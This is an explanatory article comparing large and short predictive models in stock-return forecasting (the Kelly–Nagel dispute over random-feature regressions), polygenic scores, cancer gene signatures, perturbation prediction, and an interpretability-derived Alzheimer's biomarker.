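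They expanded this list with random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap way to approximate measures of similarity in large datasets. Let x be the 15 predictor values for a month and ω a list of 15 random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Each ω gives two features:

sin(2 ω·x) and cos(2 ω·x)

where ω·x means multiplying each predictor by its random number and adding up the results. Drawing 6,000 such lists gives 12,000 features. Didisheim and colleagues used the same recipe for their 360,000 factors.

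A ridge regression then finds weights for the features from the latest 12 months and forecasts the next month's return. The strategy takes a position in the market proportional to the forecast. Kelly and colleagues moved the window forward a month at a time until 2020. Since the features are random, they repeated the process 1,000 times with different draws and averaged the performance figures.

The largest models had Sharpe ratios between 0.4 and 0.5. To separate timing skill from the ordinary reward for owning shares, Kelly and colleagues also calculated an information ratio, which is the Sharpe ratio of the part of a strategy's return that a constant holding of the market can't explain. It was about 0.3, with t-statistics between 2.6 and 2.9 (values above roughly 2 are unlikely to be due to chance). With training windows of five or ten years, the information ratio was about 0.25. The strategy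 also cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the period.

Most of the models had a negative out-of-sample R². Kelly and colleagues argue that this matters little to an investor, because forecasts that are all ten times too large have a very poor R² but the same Sharpe ratio as correctly scaled ones.

Kelly and his co-authors also proved that when the true relationship is unknown and shrinkage is optimal, both R² and the Sharpe ratio rise with every added feature. The theorem assumes a dense world, in which predictive power is, on average, spread evenly over the features. If the model already has the right form, their theory favours small models, as it does for models that price many stocks. But they think nobody has the right form, and in slides from October 2025 Kelly still advised analysts to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features.

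### How 12 returns become a forecast

Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, counted at least six papers that challenged the result. The most informative is *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025), by Stefan Nagel of the University of Chicago, whom Kelly and colleagues had thanked as the editor who handled their paper. Nagel worked out what the model does with its data when there is no explicit penalty.

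The first step holds for any ridgeless regression with more weights than observations. Its forecast can always be rewritten as a weighted sum of the outcomes in the training data. Here that means

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

where r₁ is the market's return in the latest month, r₂ the return in the month before, and so on. The 12,000 weights on the features affect the forecast only through these 12 numbers.

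The second step shows where the 12 numbers come from. Each depends on how closely the predictors today resemble the predictors just before the return in question. With thousands of random Fourier features, the regression's measure of resemblance is very close to a simple formula called a Gaussian kernel:

similarity = exp(−2 × distance²)

Distance is measured in a straight line between the two lists of 15 predictor values. Similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at 1, and 0.01 at 1.5. The regression also adjusts for how much the past months resemble one another. Kelly and colleagues rescaled their features within each window, so the formula no longer holds exactly, but Nagel found that a small correction restores it. The corrected formula uses only the original 15 predictors, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the 12,000-feature model.

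Most of the predictors change slowly. For example, this month's ratio of dividends to prices is usually closer to last month's than to the ratio a year ago. So the most recent month is normally the most similar to the current one, and its return gets the largest weight. This makes the strategy a version of momentum, which means buying after recent rises.

When the predictors barely move, their values in all 12 months are close to their current values, so the weights are large. The weights shrink towards zero as the predictors move more and those distances grow. The strategy therefore takes larger positions in calm periods than in turbulent ones, regardless of past returns.

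Given decades of data, the same method would sensibly average the returns that followed past periods resembling the present. In a 12-month window, the only such periods are the last few months.

Nagel then wrote down a rule with the same two properties:

forecast = (0.05 / V) × (12r₁ + 11r₂ + … + 1r₁₂) / 78

V is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the past 12 months. The latest return gets 12/78 of the weight, or about 15%, and the oldest gets about 1%. If the predictors become twice as variable, the position halves. The 0.05 only sets the overall size of the positions and doesn't affect the information ratio.

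| Strategy | Information ratio | t-statistic |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12,000 random features | 0.255 | 2.4 |
| Similarity formula with 15 predictors | 0.306 | 2.9 |
| One-line momentum rule | 0.388 | 3.7 |

The figure for the large model is slightly lower than the one Kelly and colleagues published, because they divided each return by its recent volatility. Nagel avoided this step, which can create a small amount of false predictability. When he included it, he got 0.296.

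When he controlled for both the market and the short rule, the large model's information ratio fell from 0.255 to 0.100, with a t-statistic of 0.9. The one-line rule therefore accounts for about two thirds of the excess return, and the rest could easily be chance. When he controlled for the similarity formula instead, the ratio was −0.013, so the formula accounts for essentially all of the large model's gains.

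### Reversed returns and scrambled predictors

A model can follow a momentum strategy because it has detected momentum in the data, or because its construction produces that strategy regardless of the data. Nagel ran two tests to distinguish between these explanations.

In the first, he added a random shock to each month's return and subtracted a fifth of it from each of the next two months' returns, so that good months tended to precede bad ones. A model that learned from returns should have stopped buying after rises. The 12,000-feature model kept buying after rises and lost money, with an information ratio of −0.193. The short rule's ratio was −0.432. The large model's loss isn't quite significant by the usual standard (its t-statistic was −1.8), but there is no sign that it detected the reversals, even though the latest market return is one of the 15 predictors.

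In the second test, Nagel left the returns alone and scrambled the predictors. He split each predictor's movement into a part that followed from its previous value and a monthly surprise. He then flipped the sign of each surprise at random and rebuilt the series, so an unexpected rise in inflation might become an unexpected fall of the same size. The new predictors were as slow-moving as the old ones and had calm and turbulent periods at the same times, but the direction of their movements was meaningless. The large model's information ratio fell only slightly, from 0.255 to 0.228, so its success can't have depended much on whether dividends, inflation or interest rates were high or low.

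The scrambling does preserve one kind of information, the volatility of the predictors, which may well help to predict returns. But the model reduces its positions in volatile periods because of the similarity formula, and would do so even if volatile periods were the best time to own shares.

Nagel's last argument is that anyone can learn very little from a year of data. Twelve observations can identify only 12 combinations of the 12,000 weights. He calculated the expected Sharpe ratio in the best case, where the model has exactly the right form and includes every relevant predictor. It is 0.017 a year with the level of noise in Kelly and colleagues' examples, and would be only about 0.10 if returns contained no noise at all. The actual strategy did several times better than that, so most of its performance must have come from something other than learning from those observations.

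None of this shows that small models are better in general. Nagel objects to the idea that a model's size can make up for a tiny sample, but he thinks there are good reasons to expect a large model with suitable shrinkage to beat an arbitrarily short one. He also considers the results for many stocks over 30 years more likely to reflect real learning.

### Kelly and Malamud's reply

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (July 2025, revised November 2025), Kelly and Malamud reply to their critics and maintain that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or evidence. Much of the reply is about how a complex model can learn from a small sample, and it distinguishes nominal complexity (the number of weights) from effective complexity.

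The usual measure of the latter is effective degrees of freedom, which captures how strongly a model's fitted values follow the outcomes it was trained on. For ridge regression with an intercept, it is

effective degrees of freedom = 1 + Σⱼ dⱼ / (dⱼ + z)

where dⱼ is the variance of the features' j-th principal component in the training data and z is the penalty. The fraction is the same one that Kozak and colleagues' method applied to each component's weight. A component that keeps 80% of its weight counts as 0.8 of a parameter. If three components have variances of 4, 1 and 0.1, and the penalty is 1, they count as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.09, which makes 2.4 with the intercept.

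Twelve months of data can vary in at most 11 independent directions around their average. Counting the average, the total therefore cannot exceed 12, whether the model has 100 features or 12,000. Extra features also shrink the weights even without any penalty, as in double descent. Kelly and Malamud call this shrinkage implicit regularization, and it explains why such a large model doesn't fail badly. It also means that 12,000 is a poor measure of how much the model has learned, and that a short description of what the model does may be possible.

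*Virtue of Complexity* (양, 2025), a set of seminar slides from Seoul National University, summarizes the specific rebuttals. On the reversal test, Kelly and Malamud respond that a model naturally fails to find a pattern if someone changes the returns but not the predictors. They also ran their own scrambling test, in which they generated false predictors that were as persistent and as correlated with each other as the real ones but unrelated to returns, and the forecasting ability disappeared.

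The two tests removed different information from the predictors, which explains why this result seems to contradict Nagel's. According to Nagel, the false predictors in Kelly and Malamud's test had constant volatility, so the model could no longer tell calm months from turbulent ones. Nagel's false predictors kept the timing of the volatility but not the direction, and the model's performance held up. Together, the tests suggest that the model got its useful information from the predictors' volatility. Kelly and Malamud can fairly say that the predictors mattered, but the one-line rule uses the same volatility.

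Their other objection is that Nagel's rule is distilled from the large model, and that nobody had proposed the rule before seeing the model's results. This is a reasonable point about who discovered the strategy, but it doesn't support the claim that the strategy needs 12,000 features.

### Averaging many small models

Another criticism was that Kelly and colleagues calculated a Sharpe ratio for each of the 1,000 random draws and then averaged the ratios. The economist Jonathan Berk pointed out in 2023 that no investor could earn such an average. In 2025, Daniel Buncic of Stockholm University averaged the forecasts first and then measured performance, and larger models no longer did better than smaller ones.

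To see why, suppose each of 1,000 small models yields a strategy with an average return of 2% and a standard deviation of 10%. Each strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, so the average ratio is also 0.2. If the correlation between any two strategies' returns is 0.25, an equal mixture of them still earns 2%, but its standard deviation is only about 5%, so its Sharpe ratio is about 0.4. With 12,000 features, one draw gives almost the same forecasts as another, so mixing them changes little. The original method therefore gave small models lower scores because of random variation that an investor could have averaged away.

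Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is itself a complex model, and they now promote such ensembles in their own right. Their reply is fair, because an average of 1,000 regressions on random waves is no easier to read than one regression on 12,000 of them. Buncic's result is therefore evidence against the benefit of a single large model, but not evidence for a short one. According to 양, Kelly and Malamud also say that the simpler models had higher Sharpe ratios but much lower information ratios.

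Buncic also put back the intercept, which Kelly and colleagues had left out. The intercept is a constant that lets a regression forecast the average return when the features have no influence. Kelly and Malamud defend leaving it out by arguing that a model with an intercept mostly learns momentum, and the returns of such a model are highly correlated with those of a momentum strategy.

### A 12-month average as the short rule

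A study from August 2026 took up the missing intercept. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, compared the large model with the plainest forecast available, the average return over the training window. (Hui Guo of the University of Cincinnati is not the Guo of the minimax theorems.)

Suppose none of the features has any predictive value. Guo and colleagues prove that the best penalty is then infinite, which sets every weight to zero and leaves only the intercept, the average return. A model without a penalty ends up near the same place if it is large enough. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, its extra error from estimating the weights is

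extra error = σ² / (P/T − 1)

when there are more features than observations, with σ² the variance of the noise and T the number of observations. With twice as many features as months, the extra error equals the noise itself. With 11 times as many it is a tenth of that, and with 1,000 times as many, a thousandth. Forecasts can therefore improve steadily as a model grows even though there is nothing to find. The model is only getting closer to the average.

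Their main comparison gives every regression an intercept and uses 12-month windows. The figures are Sharpe ratios.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Nagel's one-line rule | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, cross-validated penalty | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

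The large model's returns are nearly indistinguishable from those of the 12-month average. Over the whole period, the unpenalised model's returns had a correlation of 0.86 with the average's. Its excess return after allowing for the average and the market had a t-statistic of 1.46, or 0.69 with a cross-validated penalty. Cross-validation selected the largest available penalty in almost half of all months, and although the model has 12,000 weights, its median effective degrees of freedom was about 2.5.

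Over the full period, no strategy in the table had a higher Sharpe ratio than holding the market. Timing could still help an investor who combines a strategy with the market. In the ideal case, a market with a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 and a strategy with an information ratio of 0.3 give a combined ratio of 0.59. But the timing strategies earned significant excess returns only before 1975. Nagel likewise found that almost all the gains came before the 1970s. His own rule held up worst in the later period, so the case for replacing the large model with it depends partly on the earlier decades.

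Guo and colleagues ran a scrambling test too. They kept each month's returns but swapped in a block of features from another, randomly chosen period. Across 100 histories altered this way, the Sharpe ratio was mostly between 0.42 and 0.44. The ratio with the real features, 0.43, was at the 33rd percentile.

Guo and colleagues also explain how Kelly and colleagues could get similar results without an intercept. Over 12 months the slow-moving predictors hardly change, so many features are almost constant and can act as an intercept. When Guo and colleagues subtracted each feature's average, which prevents this, the unpenalised model's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.40 to 0.18.

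The evidence is less one-sided for the model as Kelly and colleagues ran it. Without an intercept and with the features left unchanged, its returns had a correlation of only 0.38 with those of the 12-month average. The t-statistic after allowing for the average was 1.88, just short of the usual threshold. A ten-year window with a small penalty produced a significant result, but Guo and colleagues discount it because nobody could have known in advance to choose those settings. When they let cross-validation choose the penalty, the t-statistic was 1.90, and about a quarter of the scrambled histories for that window did better. A small real effect remains possible, but these data are too weak to establish one.

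### How much shrinkage a large model needs

Guo and colleagues' theorem about infinite penalties applies when there is no signal. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, asks how much shrinkage a model with random features needs to beat a forecast of zero when the signal is weak. This extends the question that Shen and Xiu answered for ridge regression.

It defines a curve, the signal-to-noise frontier, that gives the lowest signal-to-noise ratio at which the large model beats the zero forecast for each penalty. If the penalty is below a certain level, no signal is strong enough. Above that level, a stronger signal allows a smaller penalty. The large model can never beat the zero forecast when the true effects have no particular alignment with the patterns that the features represent best.

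The relationship between predictors and returns also changes over time, so a model fitted in one decade needs a stronger signal, or more shrinkage, to remain useful in the next. If the signal is weaker in the new data than in the training data, adding features increases the loss of accuracy. Kelly's theorem assumes that the relationship stays the same, so his advice to use as many features as possible needs that condition.

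Laguerre turned this into a method for investors that estimates the average signal-to-noise ratio of market returns and sets the penalty high enough to protect against a decline in the signal. Portfolios built this way did substantially better than a short-term reversal strategy, which bets that recent price movements will reverse. So large models with enough shrinkage may have some value. But a reversal strategy is close to the opposite of momentum, and beating it doesn't show that a large model can beat the 12-month average.

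### The cost of readability when someone finds the rule

By Nagel's figures, the short, readable rule outperformed the large model, with an information ratio of 0.388 compared with 0.255. Hindsight could have improved the rule's result, because he wrote it after studying the large model on the same 90 years of returns. That risk is reduced because he chose the declining weights to imitate the large model's average weights and did not search for the most profitable pattern. The 12-month average doesn't have this problem, since it was a standard benchmark long before this dispute. It did about as well as the large model both before and after 1975.

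The similarity formula Nagel found closely reproduces the large model's decisions, but someone checking a forecast by hand would need 15 predictor values for each of 13 months. The one-line rule is much easier to follow but leaves about a third of the excess return unexplained.

Neither description was visible in the model's 12,000 weights. Kelly and colleagues examined its positions and proposed that the strategy "learns to divest leading up to recessions", which fitted 14 of 15 recessions. Nagel's analysis instead attributes this behaviour to the predictors, which tend to become more volatile around those times, and higher volatility shrinks every position. Only the first explanation implies that the model would recognise the next recession from what it had learned.

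Nagel's paper appeared in June 2025, about three years after the first version of Kelly and colleagues' working paper. Writing it took an economist who knew the mathematics of kernels and had the replication data. The 12-month window also helped, because it guaranteed that any forecast would be a combination of 12 returns. That shortcut isn't available for a model trained on 30 years of data for thousands of companies, so a short rule for such a model, if one exists, would be much harder to find.

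## How many genetic variants and genes prediction needs

Geneticists can study hundreds of thousands of people at once, while stock market forecasters have little data. Genetics therefore shows how short a list of predictors can be when data is plentiful.

Most human DNA is the same in everyone, but at millions of positions some people have one chemical letter and others have another. Geneticists call such a position a single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP. People inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so they usually have zero, one or two copies of the rarer letter. A genome-wide association study tests each SNP separately for a link with a trait. With so many tests, some links will appear by chance, so researchers usually count a SNP as significant only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 20 million.

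A polygenic score combines SNPs into a prediction:

score = β₁ × copies of variant 1 + β₂ × copies of variant 2 + …

If each copy of one variant adds 0.3 cm to height and each copy of another subtracts 0.1 cm, someone with two copies of the first and one of the second has a score of 0.5 cm.

### Height scores with 54 to seven million variants

Height is the usual test case because it is easy to measure and strongly inherited. Twin studies attribute about 80% of its variation to genes, and geneticists expect common SNPs to account for 40–50%.

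The first three association studies of height covered more than 50,000 people and found 54 significant regions of DNA, which together explained only about 5% of the variation in height, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. Larger samples revealed variants with weaker effects. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* describes a 2010 study that found 180 regions, and *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* tested a score made of 3,198 significant SNPs. The largest study, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022), combined data on 5.4 million people and found 12,111 SNPs independently linked to height.

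A SNP can improve a prediction before its link with the trait is firmly established. In *Accurate Genomic Prediction Of Human Height*, Lello, Avery and colleagues (2017) applied the lasso to data from about 453,000 people in UK Biobank, a database of the DNA and health of roughly 500,000 British volunteers. They ranked 645,589 SNPs by how strongly each was linked with height on its own, kept the top 100,000 and used the lasso to select among them. As they lowered the penalty, the correlation between predicted and actual height in 5,000 other people rose steeply until several thousand SNPs had nonzero weights. It peaked at about 0.64, with roughly 20,000 SNPs.

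The densest scores use millions of SNPs. *Leveraging functional genomic annotations and genome coverage to improve polygenic prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SBayesRC, a Bayesian method that analyses about seven million SNPs together. Its prior resembles the spike-and-slab prior that Giannone and colleagues used for economic data, but allows several ranges of effect size. The method averages over many plausible combinations of effects, so nearly every SNP gets some weight.

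| Score | People used to build it | Variants | Variation in height explained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Significant regions, first three studies | Over 50,000 | 54 | About 5% |
| Significant regions, 2010 | Over 180,000 | 180 | About 10% |
| Significant SNPs | 1.2 million | 3,198 | 31.6% |
| Significant SNPs, Yengo and colleagues | 5.4 million | 12,111 | 40% |
| Lasso, Lello and colleagues | 453,000 | About 20,000 | About 40% |
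| SBayesRC, Zheng and colleagues | 700,000 | About 7 million | 40% |
| All SNPs in a standard panel, Yengo and colleagues | 5.4 million | About 1 million | 45% |

Researchers tested these scores on different groups of people, so differences of a few percentage points between studies mean little. The best comparison is within the study by Yengo and colleagues, where both scores come from the same data. Using only the significant SNPs removes almost 99% of the predictors and lowers the variation explained from 45% to 40%.

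Lello and colleagues explained about as much with less than a tenth as many people. The significance threshold limits false discoveries, but a prediction can still be accurate if it includes some irrelevant SNPs with small weights. With more data, the useful SNPs eventually become significant too, as the earlier calculations on weak effects suggest. Lello and colleagues estimate that when genes explain half of a trait's variation, the lasso needs about 30 people for every SNP that affects the trait. For 15,000 such SNPs, that would be 450,000 people.

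Prediction accuracy for height may be close to its limit. Another dense method, described in *Incorporating functional priors improves polygenic prediction accuracy in UK Biobank and 23andMe*, explained 41.3% of the variation in height, and increasing the training data to 1.1 million people raised this only to 43.1%. Other traits are harder to predict. SBayesRC explained 16% of the variation in body mass index (BMI) with the same 700,000 people. The lasso explained about 9% of the variation in educational attainment with roughly 10,000 SNPs, and its accuracy for that trait was still rising with sample size.

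A height score with 12,111 terms is sparse compared with one that has a million, but nobody could check every term. Each variant explains an average of 0.003% of the variation in height, so cutting the list to a readable length would lose most of the accuracy. A list of 180 variants chosen today would probably still predict height better than the one from 2010, because larger studies estimate each effect more precisely.

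A much shorter method predicts height from the average of the parents' heights instead of from genetic variants. In 2009 Yurii Aulchenko and colleagues compared Francis Galton's Victorian-era version of this method with the 54 variants then known. Galton's method explained about 40% of the variation in height, as much as the large genetic scores do now. The parents' heights reflect the combined effects of thousands of variants and some of the family's circumstances. But the average is the same for all of a couple's children, so it can't predict which of two brothers will be taller.

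### Neighbouring variants as substitutes

A sparse score can replace a dense one partly because people inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together, a correlation called linkage disequilibrium. Suppose one variant adds 0.5 cm per copy, and nine neighbours have no effect but almost always accompany it. A dense score might give each of the ten a weight of 0.05, while a sparse score gives one of them the full 0.5, and their predictions are nearly identical. Even if the sparse score includes a neighbour whose correlation with the causal variant is 0.95, it captures 0.95², or 90%, of the variation due to that variant.

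Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues (2026), in *Univariate-guided sparse regression for Biobank-scale high-dimensional omics data*, compared sparse and dense scores on 336,442 people in UK Biobank. Their method, uniLasso, first fits a separate regression for each SNP and then uses a lasso to choose among the resulting predictions. A SNP's weight can't change sign between the two steps. In the ordinary lasso score for height, 12% of the selected SNPs had the opposite sign from their separate regressions, so a variant that was more common in tall people could lower the prediction. PRS-CS, the dense method, gives some weight to all of its variants, up to 750,510 of them.

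| Trait | Lasso | uniLasso | PRS-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height (R²) | 0.713 with 55,038 variants | 0.707 with 34,256 | 0.681 |
| BMI (R²) | 0.119 with 33,076 | 0.103 with 18,833 | 0.129 |
| Asthma (AUC) | 0.619 with 5,556 | 0.620 with 3,030 | 0.617 |
| Coronary heart disease (AUC) | 0.758 with 2,615 | 0.757 with 1,009 | 0.766 |

All these figures include the effects of age, sex and ancestry, so they can't be compared with the 40% for height above. Dense scoring has no consistent advantage here. PRS-CS did best on BMI and heart disease, but it also had data from a Finnish study, and without that data it beat the lasso on none of the four traits. PRS-CS also had a disadvantage, because it works from the summary results of association studies, whereas the lasso uses each person's DNA. The extra sparsity of uniLasso barely reduced accuracy except on BMI, where R² fell by 13%. Since age and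 sex contribute equally to both BMI figures, the genetic part must have fallen by more than 13%.

In *Development of a polygenic risk score to improve screening for fracture risk*, a lasso score with 21,717 SNPs explained 23.2% of the variation in an ultrasound measure of the heel. None of the traditional polygenic scores explained more, and age, sex and BMI explained 4%.

Because variants can substitute for one another, the choice of variants is unstable. The lasso and uniLasso lists shared only 27–36% of their combined SNPs, depending on the trait. When Richland and colleagues refitted uniLasso on ten random selections of three quarters of the data, pairs of lists shared 36% on average, even though most people in one selection were also in the other. The researchers warn against treating the selected SNPs as causes.

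It also makes scores less accurate in other populations, where different variants tend to occur together. The 12,111 SNPs that explain 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry explain about 10–20% in other groups. The share explained by the full panel drops from 45% to about 14–24%. Yengo and colleagues found similar effects across ancestries, so they attribute most of the decline to differences in linkage disequilibrium and in how common the variants are.

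Extra information about SNPs can help a model find the real causes. Zheng and colleagues gave SBayesRC 96 annotations, which describe, for example, whether a SNP alters a protein or lies in a stretch of DNA that evolution has preserved. Compared with an earlier method, moving from one million to seven million SNPs improved accuracy by 2.8% on average, and adding the annotations alone improved it by 3.2%. Doing both improved it by 14.2%, and by about 34% for people of African ancestry. The annotations help more with the longer list because the shorter one often omits the real cause, and the SNP standing in for it may have the wrong annotation. These results support the view that accuracy depends on how researchers describe the inputs, although the improved model is still dense.

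### The omnigenic hypothesis and a trait with few variants

In 2017, the geneticists Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the omnigenic hypothesis to explain these long lists. Under this hypothesis, a limited number of core genes affect a trait directly. But genes regulate each other through dense networks, so a variant that changes the activity of almost any gene in the relevant cells also slightly affects the core genes. Together, these small indirect effects account for most of the inherited variation. Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height.

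The findings of Yengo and colleagues partly support this hypothesis. Their 12,111 SNPs account for nearly all the variation that geneticists attribute to common SNPs, and they lie in 7,209 segments covering about 21% of the genome. A few core genes would account for far less of the genome, but most of the genome still has little detectable influence. The SNPs are most concentrated around genes with a known role in growth, as expected if some genes affect the trait more directly than others. Critics of the hypothesis, including the geneticist Naomi Wray, doubt that most traits have a small, well-defined set of core genes.

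If the hypothesis is right, someone who could measure the activity of the core genes might be able to use a much shorter model. The DNA sequence records only the many distant influences on them.

Predicting eye colour takes far fewer variants. IrisPlex, a forensic test that researchers developed using data from a few thousand Dutch people, predicts eye colour from six SNPs. Its AUCs are about 0.9 for blue and brown eyes, but it is much less accurate for colours in between. One SNP near a pigment gene provides most of the information. A person can check a six-term score, so a readable model loses little accuracy here.

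### Gene lists that predict breast cancer

Gene expression is how active each gene is in a tissue sample, and it can differ between cells with the same DNA. A gene-expression signature is a list of genes whose activity predicts an outcome. Doctors use two commercial signatures to estimate the risk that breast cancer will return. Oncotype DX measures 21 genes, five of them for reference, and MammaPrint measures 70. The two lists share only one gene, but when Cheng Fan and colleagues applied both signatures to tumour data in 2006, their risk classifications matched for about four fifths of the patients.

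The 70 genes came from a study of fewer than 100 patients. In 2005 Liat Ein-Dor and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that the genes most strongly linked to survival changed considerably depending on which patients were included. Other lists of 70 genes from the same data predicted outcomes about as well. In 2006 Ein-Dor and colleagues estimated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes. *Removing the association of random gene sets and survival time in cancers* also notes that the gene signatures published over two decades overlap little.

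Even a gene list unrelated to cancer can seem to predict survival. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested gene signatures of laughter after a meal, social defeat in mice and the location of skin cells. All three were significantly associated with breast cancer outcomes. The researchers also compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random gene lists of the same size. Twenty-eight of the 47 did not predict outcomes significantly better than the random lists, and 11 did worse than the median random list.

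Random lists work because fast-growing tumours are more dangerous and the activity of many genes rises or falls with the rate of cell division. A list of a few dozen genes will probably include some that track that rate. *Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks* reports that the successful random signatures were significantly linked to genes involved in tumour growth. Similarly, in the earlier example of 1,000 noisy measures of one hidden quantity, the average of any ten was nearly as good as the average of all 1,000.

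Cancer researchers have disputed how damaging this is. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends its own signature, points out that the three irrelevant signatures had fairly weak effects, with about twice the rate of bad outcomes in the high-risk group, and that Venet and colleagues had tested them on only one group of patients. The article also reports signatures that a computer had optimised on one group of patients. These had much stronger effects, with more than 20 times the rate of bad outcomes in the high-risk group, but were useless on other groups of patients.

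*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* reports that published signatures outperform random ones under a different significance test. This is compatible with Venet and colleagues' finding, since 36 of the 47 published signatures they tested did at least as well as the median random list. On the whole, the published signatures contain some extra information, but for most of them it wasn't enough to distinguish them from random lists.

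A short signature can therefore be useful for prediction but explain the disease poorly. A doctor who concludes that these 21 or 70 genes drive the cancer would have named different genes if given another list that predicts equally well. "The tumour's cells are dividing quickly" would be a shorter and more stable explanation, because many of the lists reflect how quickly the cells divide.

### Large cell models and linear baselines

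Biologists also want to predict how gene activity changes when they switch a gene on or off, because testing every gene in every kind of cell would be too expensive. Several groups have built foundation models to make these predictions. These models are large neural networks trained on data from millions of cells and then adapted to particular tasks.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple rules. The first test used data from experiments that increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. One simple rule added up the changes caused by each gene in the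 pair. If one gene raises a third gene's activity by 2 units on a logarithmic scale and the other lowers it by 0.5, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5. Every deep learning model had a substantially larger error than this rule, which used no data on pairs.

None of the complex models was better at identifying interactions between two genes than a rule that predicts no change from untreated cells. The models should have had an advantage there, because adding the two genes' separate effects fails when the genes interact. For most genes, several of the models gave almost the same prediction regardless of which genes the experimenters had altered.

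The second test covered the effects of altering single genes that weren't altered in the training experiments. None of the deep models consistently beat predicting the average change across the training experiments, or a linear model based on ten principal components. The best method was a linear model trained on experiments on another type of cell. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also put what the foundation models had learned about genes into a linear model. This model predicted at least as well as the one foundation model they could compare it with, but it didn't consistently beat a linear model without that information.

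The comparison covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells. It is also better evidence about the effect of a model's form than of its length. Anyone can check the addition rule, but the linear model's components still combine thousands of gene measurements.

Later results have been more mixed, partly because researchers disagree about what to measure. Suppose three genes have activity levels of 10, 50 and 100 before an experiment and 12, 49 and 100 afterward. Predicting no change gives a correlation of more than 0.999 with the final levels, even though it misses both changes. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets using 24 measures. Most correlations with the final levels were above 0.95, and the methods looked alike on this measure. When the researchers examined which genes had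 changed, a neural network called PerturbNet was best at predicting the effects of new genes and combinations. No method consistently predicted well for new cell types.

Some recent deep models beat simple baselines. The September 2026 review *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* reports that TxPert, which uses databases of known relationships between genes, beat the addition rule and other baselines on new genes, new combinations and new cell lines. State, a large model trained on many kinds of cell, outperformed averages and linear models, with the largest gains on the most varied data. An April 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concluded that the question is still unsettled.

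Linear models have improved too. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, describe BiPert, which represents the effect of switching off a gene as

change in gene activity = V × U

U is a list of 50 numbers for the gene that was switched off, and is the same in every cell line. V is a table that converts those numbers into changes in 2,000 genes, and each cell line has its own. On four cell lines, the correlation between BiPert's predictions and the actual changes averaged 0.47. The previous linear method scored 0.38, and State also scored lower than BiPert. A model that used outside information about genes scored 0.48, but BiPert did slightly better than that model on a second pair of cell lines (0.25 versus 0.24).

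In this test, BiPert could use results from the new cell line for 80% of the genes that experimenters had switched off. With results for only ten genes, a version of BiPert designed for small samples scored 0.355, while averaging the other cell lines scored 0.320. V contains 100,000 numbers for each cell line, so BiPert is not a short model.

Sharma and Zelezniak also tested the reverse task, identifying the switched-off gene from a cell's activity. They compared how often a linear method and ExPert, a neural network, ranked the right gene in the top ten of 1,157 candidates. On new cell lines, the linear method succeeded 54% of the time and ExPert 43%. On cells from new donors, the rates were 38% and 26%. But when the training data included the same donor's cells under different conditions, ExPert succeeded 75% of the time and the linear method 44%. Whether the linear method loses accuracy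 here depends on how closely the new cells resemble those in the training data.

### A short Alzheimer's test from a large model

In January 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which describes how a large model led researchers to a short list of predictors. The biotechnology company Prima Mente had built the model, Pleiades, which has seven billion weights, and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. The researchers looked for the signals Pleiades used to detect the disease.

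The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into features, then estimated how strongly each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier work on Alzheimer's had focused on methylation, the chemical tags that help control genes.

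The researchers then calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled their 81 training participants and kept the 11 measures that their selection procedure chose at least 90% of the time. A logistic regression on those 11 had an AUC of 0.78 in a separate group of 25 people. Regressions based on methylation or on the fragments' cells of origin had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.54. Combining all three kinds of measure raised the AUC to 0.84.

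It is unclear how much of the large model's accuracy the short version kept. Goodfire reports that Pleiades performs about as well as leading protein tests for Alzheimer's, but the text gives no AUC for Pleiades on the same 25 people. With so few people, the short model's accuracy is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.56 to 0.95 and overlaps the interval for methylation, so even the advantage over older biomarkers could be due to chance.

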